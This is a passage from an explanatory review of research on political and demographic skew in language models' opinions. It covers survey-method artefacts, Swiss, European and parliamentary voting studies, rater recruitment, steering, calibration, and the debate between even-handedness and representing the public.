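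The reward models that Elle tested fit the explanation fairly well too. They ranked people with low incomes high and people at the ideological extremes low, as models that answer evenly would. Elle treats the similar rankings across reward models (an average correlation of 0.67 over all the groups) as a sign of shared social bias, but models that answer nearly evenly would produce similar rankings without sharing any opinions. The reward models can't all have answered equally evenly, since their overall scores on another dataset ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Comparing each group's score with the score it would get from a model that answers evenly could show how much of the ranking reflects the models' opinions.

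Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people after preference tuning could be an artefact of the survey method, but the evidence on ideology is against this. Answers spread evenly across the options would have favoured moderates, but text-davinci-003 matched liberals better. A strong preference for the letter A could have favoured liberals if Pew tended to list liberal answers first, but the gap grew slightly when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options. The census questions are also a hard test of whether a model's answers are stable. A model has no sex or income, so there is little reason for its answers about them to be stable, whereas training could well have given it a consistent answer on gun control.

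The case for income and schooling is weaker, because text-davinci-003's near-certainty could have produced those smaller gaps.

Some of the differences between countries in GlobalOpinionQA may also reflect how divided each country's people are. But a model that split its answers evenly would average near the middle of each question's scale, so even splitting can't explain why some newer models land beyond Sweden on the values map.

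### Option order in newer models

Some later models are also sensitive to the order of the answer options. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92 percent of the time. Averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the answer scale moved a small Microsoft model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than enough to hide the gaps between groups in OpinionQA.

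The order of the answer options affects larger models less. Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options for their deployed models, and the answers stayed largely the same for all but Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest. The answers also held up reasonably well when the researchers reworded the instruction. Order effects are therefore a good reason to distrust results from a small model tested with only one order, but they don't explain the liberal lean of large models well.

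In the European study, Wightman and colleagues asked for a number on a scale instead of an option letter and let the models reply freely. However, they did not vary the wording or reverse the scales. The 21 questions on basic values all run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", so a model that tended to give low numbers would seem to endorse every value, from obedience to adventure.

### Staying near the middle

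A model can also gain points by avoiding the ends of a scale. Under the European study's scoring, a model that picks the midpoint of a five-point scale is at most two steps from any respondent, so it scores at least 0.60. A model that picks one end can score as low as 0.20. Wightman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to answer at the midpoint. They also had the highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that Claude represents Europeans better than GPT does.

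Midpoint answers also tend to be closer to those of people who avoid extreme answers, which could create false gaps between groups. To check for this, the researchers compared each person's score with how far that person's answers were, on average, from the midpoint. They also scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Since it has no opinions, any gaps between its scores for different groups must come from how those groups use the scale. Its scores did differ between groups, but not in the pattern of the main results. The researchers allow that this effect may contribute to the results for some groups.

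The first check found a clear link between giving more extreme answers and matching the model less well for Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7. Country also explained more variance for Opus 4.6 than for any other model. If people in some countries choose extreme answers more readily, part of that result may reflect their style of answering. But country also mattered for the eight models without such a clear link, so the finding doesn't depend on Opus 4.6.

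Reducing a model to one answer per question is a smaller problem in this study than in OpinionQA. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer, and the score measures how far that answer is from their own. A united group scores higher than a divided one only if its members are, on average, closer to the model's answer. The reduction does discard some information about how much a model's answers vary. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 percent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 percent.

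### Refusals and the language of the prompt

Refusals remove some of the questions on which people disagree most. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer about 21 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 about 5 percent and Mistral Large less than 1 percent. Most of the eight questions the researchers left out concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. One was about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Leaving out such questions changed the models' overall scores by at most about 0.03, but it probably made liberals and conservatives look more alike.

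Forcing a model to choose has the opposite drawback of producing opinions that users might rarely see. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports a 2023 test with 62 political questions. When GPT-4 could answer freely, it declined to give an opinion on 84 percent of them and answered 8 percent directly. When the researchers made it pick from a list, it answered about 80 percent.

The European study used only English prompts, so it may overstate the differences between countries if models answer more like Bulgarians when asked in Bulgarian. How much this matters depends on the model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested how models vote on Swiss referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98 percent of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94 percent, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58 percent and Mistral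 Large on 50 percent. Language can also affect whether a model answers at all. When given only a short summary of each proposal, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98 percent of the time in German and 54 percent of the time in Romansh.

### Progressive on a questionnaire, centrist on a ballot

Barmettler mainly asked whether a model's answers to a political questionnaire predict how it would vote on actual proposals. The questionnaire was Smartvote, which Swiss voters use to find candidates they agree with. Barmettler first compared 66 models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament, then compared eight leading models' votes on 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026 with the parties' official recommendations.

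| Result for the eight models | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between agreement with a party and how far right it is | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Agreement with the centre party compared with the Social Democrats | 4 points lower | 22 points higher |

The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but mostly agreed with centrist ones on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referenda (the correlation was −0.25, not significant with eight models).

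Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less, even if it is no more right-wing. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this description well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

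One other possible explanation is a bias towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested more than 37,000 variations of questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun found this bias in English, whereas people usually tend to agree. The main Swiss test was in German, so the finding may not apply to it. Rewriting the proposals so that "yes" meant keeping the current law would help to separate caution from a preference for the word "no".

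Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98 percent of the time, and the models' training text probably included news about many of these votes. Memory could explain the move to the centre, although Barmettler argues that it would not. A model that always repeated the result would agree most with whichever party won most often, and centre parties tend to win more referenda than parties at either end. For six models with known release dates, Barmettler found no significant difference between votes held before and after release, but two of these models had only eight later votes each, too few to detect a moderate difference.

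The contrast between principles and practice is also less clear-cut than the title suggests. Smartvote includes some concrete proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Its questions came with arguments for and against, whereas in the main referendum test the models saw only a short summary. The two tests also used different answer scales, which affects how far agreement fell, though Barmettler argues it can't reverse the direction.

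Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, got a different result with real proposals. They asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch and 10,584 Norwegian parliamentary motions. They also used 2,480 Spanish motions, on which models could abstain as well. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the instruction changed some individual votes, mainly by smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

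So the lean persists when the proposals are real. However, these models were older and mostly much smaller than the Swiss study's, and a habit of voting "for" could have raised their agreement with parties that support many motions. Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem of voting habits in another test, which gave models the same motion with and without the name of the party proposing it. Any constant preference for "for" or "against" should mostly cancel out in that comparison. Most models, especially GPT-4o mini, became less supportive when a right-wing party was named as the proposer. This is good evidence of a political lean, though it concerns parties rather than policies.

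Because results differ so much between tests, it is best to name the questionnaire along with any claim about how liberal a model is.

### Survey answers and ordinary use

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between "support" and "oppose". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) criticizes closed questions for this reason and adds that a model may recognize them as a test.

Aldahoul and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the lean carries over. They took 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT and put each user's question to five newer models. Three other models then labelled each reply conservative, neutral or liberal. The table covers the 883 conversations that all three labelled, and counts a label when at least two agreed.

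| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original replies) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

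All the models leaned liberal overall, as they did in the survey, but most of their replies were neutral. The researchers say the two tests agree in general direction rather than on particular issues.

The judging is a weak point. The three judges agreed only modestly (average kappa 0.38), and all came from companies whose models they judged. If the judges lean left, they may also have labelled some liberal replies as neutral, in which case the true lean would be larger than the table shows.

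*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models also adapted strongly when users stated a political preference. Among the open models, this preference accounted for 12 to 37 percent of the variation in answers after allowing for other factors, while no other characteristic accounted for more than 2 percent. A conservative who mentions their politics may therefore get quite different answers from the default ones that surveys measure.

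Larger tests of ordinary use are now possible. *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests taken from real conversations, which gives about 2.5 million prompts. Researchers could use these to check whether a model's survey answer on an issue predicts the essays it writes about that issue.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

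Absolute scores are a poor guide to how well a model represents anyone, because midpoint answers and even splits can raise them. In the European study, absolute scores were also less stable than the differences between groups.

However, a stable ranking is not always meaningful, because a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options also produces one. The rankings from base models and reward models are doubtful for this reason. The finding that post-trained models match liberals more closely than conservatives is much more secure, because it also appears with shuffled options, reworded questions and real conversations, none of which shares all the faults of a single questionnaire.

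The European rankings by country, education and income passed the check for midpoint answers, which makes them more credible than the corresponding results for text-davinci-003. But they come from one questionnaire, in one language, with one wording of each question. The tests with real conversations measured only political lean, so they don't show whether a model's ordinary replies are closer to the opinions of graduates or well-paid people.

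## What does each explanation imply for correcting the skew?

A remedy aimed at the wrong cause could leave the skew in place. If nationality causes the skew, developers should recruit raters from more countries and build local versions of their models. If social position causes it, they should recruit more people who left school early or earn little, whatever their nationality. If ideology causes it, they need political balance among raters, in the training text or in the principles they write for their models.

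In this invented example, raters choose between two answers, A and B. In the first case, only schooling matters. In every country, 30 percent of the public are graduates, and 70 percent of graduates prefer A, compared with 40 percent of other people. In the second case, only country matters, and 70 percent of people in the developer's home country prefer A, compared with 40 percent everywhere else. The table shows support for A on three possible panels.

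| | Graduates from the home country | Graduates from fifty countries | A cross-section of the home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only schooling matters | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Only country matters | 70% | 41% | 70% |

If only schooling matters, recruiting graduates from 49 more countries as raters would not correct the skew. OpenAI's early raters resembled such a panel of graduates from many countries. Localising the model could fail in the same way, because a Bangladeshi version tuned by graduates in Dhaka would match the opinions of Bangladeshi graduates.

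In the European data, country and social characteristics each explained a good deal that the other did not, so a panel of raters would need variety in both, including early school leavers from Bulgaria as well as from Sweden. Balancing ideology is harder, because "left" and "right" mean different things in different countries. Developers would probably have to balance raters' views on particular issues within each country. A panel can do little to correct the skew if all the answers it rates express similar values.

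### Raters from 75 countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate their replies. They found the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. In the United States and Britain, they matched their samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas meant to give each world region similar weight.

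Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the person rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The models' rankings depended on where the raters came from. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be noise, since rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. The regions are also crude categories; for example, Israelis made up 94 percent of the Middle Eastern group.

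Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small panel from the American sample, found the model it rated highest, and checked how much other Americans liked that model. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the population liked less than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose models that the population as a whole liked slightly more, but that people who were not white liked less.

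American participants usually preferred another model even when the most popular one was available. They chose it 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

PRISM is a better test of recruiting by country than of recruiting by social position. All participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample still skews White, Western and educated. None of the quotas covered schooling. The background questions included education but not income or political views, so they can't show whether the panel was liberal or well-off. Participants also rated finished models, so the study shows that different people prefer different models, but not that training on their ratings would change a model's opinions.

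### Telling a model whom to answer for

Steering needs no new raters, but it helps only a little. Santurkar and colleagues steered their models towards 22 groups of Americans on 500 contentious questions. They tried three methods: placing an answer to an earlier survey question before the new one, adding a short self-description, and telling the model to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question they kept the method that came closest to the group's real answers. This overstates the benefit of steering, since a user would not know which method to pick.

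Even so, the gains were modest. Steering moved most models closer to the group they were imitating, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. If steering raises one group's score from 0.72 to 0.75 and another's from 0.68 to 0.71, the gap is still 0.04.

Qi and colleagues found much the same for countries. Naming the country brought GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers slightly closer to those of its people and weakened the advantages of rich countries and of Western countries, but both advantages remained significant. Even then, a country whose income was one standard deviation higher was 0.56 standard deviations closer to the model.

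A likely reason is that steering can only draw on what a model has already learned. If the training text contains little by or about poor Bangladeshis, telling the model to answer as one of them can't supply their opinions.

### Correcting the percentages afterwards

Another approach is to adjust the model's percentages after it produces them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* tested this with 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. Suppose a model gives 60/20/20/0 for a question's four options, but people answered 25/50/10/15. A regression learns from examples like this how far to raise or lower the model's percentages, and then adjusts them on new questions.

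This calibration raised scores by an average of 16.3 points out of 100, and one to ten examples were often enough. Naming the group in the prompt did not reliably help. It raised the five main models' average score only from 80.1 to 81.1 when they gave percentages.

The next table shows which gaps the calibration closed. The models were not told which group their percentages were for, and the researchers compared the same percentages with each group's answers. The first three rows use the Wellcome Global Monitor, a worldwide survey about science and health, and the last three use OpinionQA. All scores are averages over five models.

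| Groups compared | Scores before | Scores after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Central Africa | 86.3, 69.7 | 85.7, 81.1 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Higher education and primary schooling only | 84.7, 78.2 | 87.5, 85.1 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Richest and poorest fifth | 85.4, 81.6 | 90.6, 88.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| American postgraduates and early school leavers | 83.4, 82.4 | 86.6, 85.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
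| Americans with incomes of $100,000 or more and under $30,000 | 82.3, 84.9 | 85.5, 88.3 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Liberal and very conservative Americans | 83.7, 76.8 | 86.8, 80.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

The worldwide gaps narrowed, but the American ones hardly changed, including the largest, the gap by ideology. You would expect the ideology gap to persist if liberals and very conservative people disagree, because one set of percentages can't match both groups.

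Part of the narrowing by education may be the same effect as the narrowing by region, since people with only primary schooling are more common in poor countries. Each group also had only four to six test examples, so small changes in the table mean little.

Calibration is useful for estimating poll results. It does not correct the skew in a chatbot, because it adjusts the percentages after the model has produced them and does not change the model's answers.

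### What happens when users mention their politics

Users can unintentionally steer a model by saying something about themselves. *Framing the Narrative* put short biographies before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The 2,700 biographies varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, but did not mention income.

The table shows how far two of these traits moved the answers on a five-point scale, with the other traits held constant. A positive number means the first kind of user got answers closer to the position liberals usually take.

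| Model | Liberal rather than conservative | Postgraduate degree rather than no formal education |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.47 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.15 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Command A | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

Stating a user's ideology moved every model's answers at least about six times as far as stating their education did. After allowing for the other factors, education accounted for no more than 0.4 percent of the variation in any model's answers. Most models seem to treat a degree as weak evidence that the user is liberal. These results measure how models adapt to users, so they don't show that education is unimportant in predicting whose opinions models match by default.

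Six of the eight models adjusted their answers more for liberal users than for conservative ones. GPT-6 Luna's answers shifted by 0.51 for a liberal user and 0.17 for a conservative one, compared with its answers for a user described as ideologically neutral. Conservatives who mention their politics may therefore get less correction, though they usually start further from the model's default answers.

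Word choice can have a similar effect. When the researchers replaced one side's preferred terms with the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", the seven open models switched sides on 16.9 percent of the paired questions and the three closed models on 4.2 percent.

The study calls this ideological mimicry. It could reduce the mismatch for people who reveal their politics, but only by giving liberals and conservatives different answers to the same question. Santurkar and colleagues warned in 2023 that steerable models could create echo chambers. The newer study did not compare the shifted answers with real conservatives' views, so answers tailored to conservatives may still differ from what conservatives think.

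### Whether to match the public at all

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding problems, and say developers should not blindly optimise for it. A model that matched some groups perfectly would repeat their racist views. A single answer on abortion also cannot match the views of both Democrats and Republicans.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* makes this objection in terms of human rights. In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan did. A model that matched opinion in Tajikistan would usually say that it can be justified.

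The researchers also tested whether models less aligned with WEIRD countries conflict more with human rights principles. Five models answered the survey, and three models judged by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of the human rights declaration adopted by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The table gives the share of answers with at least one violation under each declaration.

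| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% |

BLOOM, the least WEIRD of the five models, did worst under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD overall, did about as well as Qwen, one of the least WEIRD, and did worst of the five under the ASEAN declaration. Such an uneven pattern across five models is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

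The counts are also debatable. One flagged answer was that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, which describes a violation without approving of it. However, the judges agreed with the researchers' classification on 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers.

The argument from principle doesn't depend on these counts, because the figure for Tajikistan alone shows that matching a public's opinions can mean endorsing violence. This is a strong reason not to localise a model by copying national averages on every question. But it doesn't justify ignoring what Tajiks or early school leavers think about questions that no human rights document settles, such as taxes or how to plan a wedding.

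### Even-handedness instead of matching

OpenAI and Anthropic have instead set goals of political even-handedness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

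Making a model even-handed can make it match the public less closely, which lowers its alignment score. Suppose 80 percent of people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. A model that says "yes" 80 percent of the time gets an alignment score of 1, one that always says "yes" gets 0.80, and one that gives the two sides equal weight gets only 0.70.

Anthropic tested six models with thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results depend somewhat on what counts as even-handed. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of the responses, its grades differed most from the Claude grader's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

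OpenAI's bias scores were about 30 percent lower for GPT-5 than for its earlier models. MediaPost quotes the company's estimate that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's live responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, presumably few of which concern politics, so it doesn't contradict the liberal lean that Aldahoul and colleagues found in replies to political questions.

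A more important limitation here is that OpenAI wrote all the test prompts in American English about American issues, as Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out. Such a test can detect a lean towards Democrats but not a skew by country, because a model balanced between the two American parties could still answer questions about religion or family life very differently from most Egyptians.

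One argument for even-handedness is that people in every country and social class disagree, so a model that adopts a group's majority view fails the rest of that group. Even-handedness also doesn't require knowing who the user is or guessing from a stereotype, and it keeps a company from pushing millions of people towards one side. There is some evidence that users want even-handed models. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and more of them trusted the models when a small change to the prompt made the answers more neutral.

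People in PRISM rated the importance of a model's alignment with values at 54 out of 100 on average, though they disagreed widely, and rated qualities such as factual accuracy at 86 to 89. Developers also have a political reason to prefer neutrality. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that an American executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of government, though it was not clear how companies could comply.

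The case for representation is that somebody has to decide which sides deserve equal treatment, and those decisions can have the same skew. A test of balance between political parties would not reveal that a model neglects early school leavers or the rural poor, because these groups are not parties. Many requests also have no neutral answer. Someone who asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents wants advice, and any useful advice gives more weight to some values than to others. Refusing to answer does not solve this, since Santurkar and colleagues count even a refusal as expressing an opinion, and PRISM's participants gave refusals lower ratings. Kirk and colleagues also argue, on grounds of justice, that people who have to live with a technology should have a say in how it behaves.

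Each case is stronger for some requests than for others. Even-handedness seems the better aim when a user asks about a disputed policy, because the user can weigh the arguments and decide. Good personal advice depends on what matters to the person asking, and a developer who has consulted only graduates, or only Americans, is likely to miss some of it.

Even on policy, developers could use opinion surveys to choose which positions to test. For Egypt, they would then check whether a model gives equal care to the positions Egyptians hold, including those more common among people with little schooling, instead of translating a dispute between Democrats and Republicans into Arabic.
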